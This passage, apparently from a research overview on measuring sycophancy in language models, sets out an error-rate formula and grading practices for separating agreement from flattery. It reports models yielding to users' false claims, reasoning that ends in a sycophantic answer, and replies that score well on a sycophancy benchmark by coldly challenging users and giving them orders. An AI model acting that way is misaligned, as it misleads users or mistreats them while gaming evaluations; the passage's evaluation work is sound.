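The two agreement rates belong together. Let $S$ be the rate for false claims, $G$ the rate for true claims and $r$ the share of users' claims that are true. If the model answers correctly whenever it rejects a false claim, its error rate is

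$$E = (1 - r)\,S + r\,(1 - G)$$

Training a model to agree less with false claims can raise its overall error rate if it also agrees less with true ones. Suppose that 80% of claims are true and that training cuts $S$, the rate of agreement with false claims, from 30% to 10%. If $G$, the rate of agreement with true claims, also falls from 100% to 70%, as in the neutral prompts of *Dual-Stance Evaluation*, the error rate rises from 6% to 26%.

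Human and model graders should score agreement and flattery separately, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) does with two nine-point scales. Otherwise, deleting a compliment could lower the sycophancy score even if the model gives in to users as often as before. Under the grading rules in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a polite opening doesn't count as sycophancy if the reply goes on to correct the user, but "You are right" often does, even with a correction after it. For reasoning models, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, because reasoning that shows no sycophancy can still end in a sycophantic answer.

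Warmth is on the list because some benchmarks give better scores to replies without it. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the most direct way to score well on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, is to never acknowledge the user's feelings and to challenge whatever the user assumes. *FIGS* had a model reply this way to 200 requests for advice or support, and the model also gave users orders. ELEPHANT doesn't measure what users lose when a model treats them like this.
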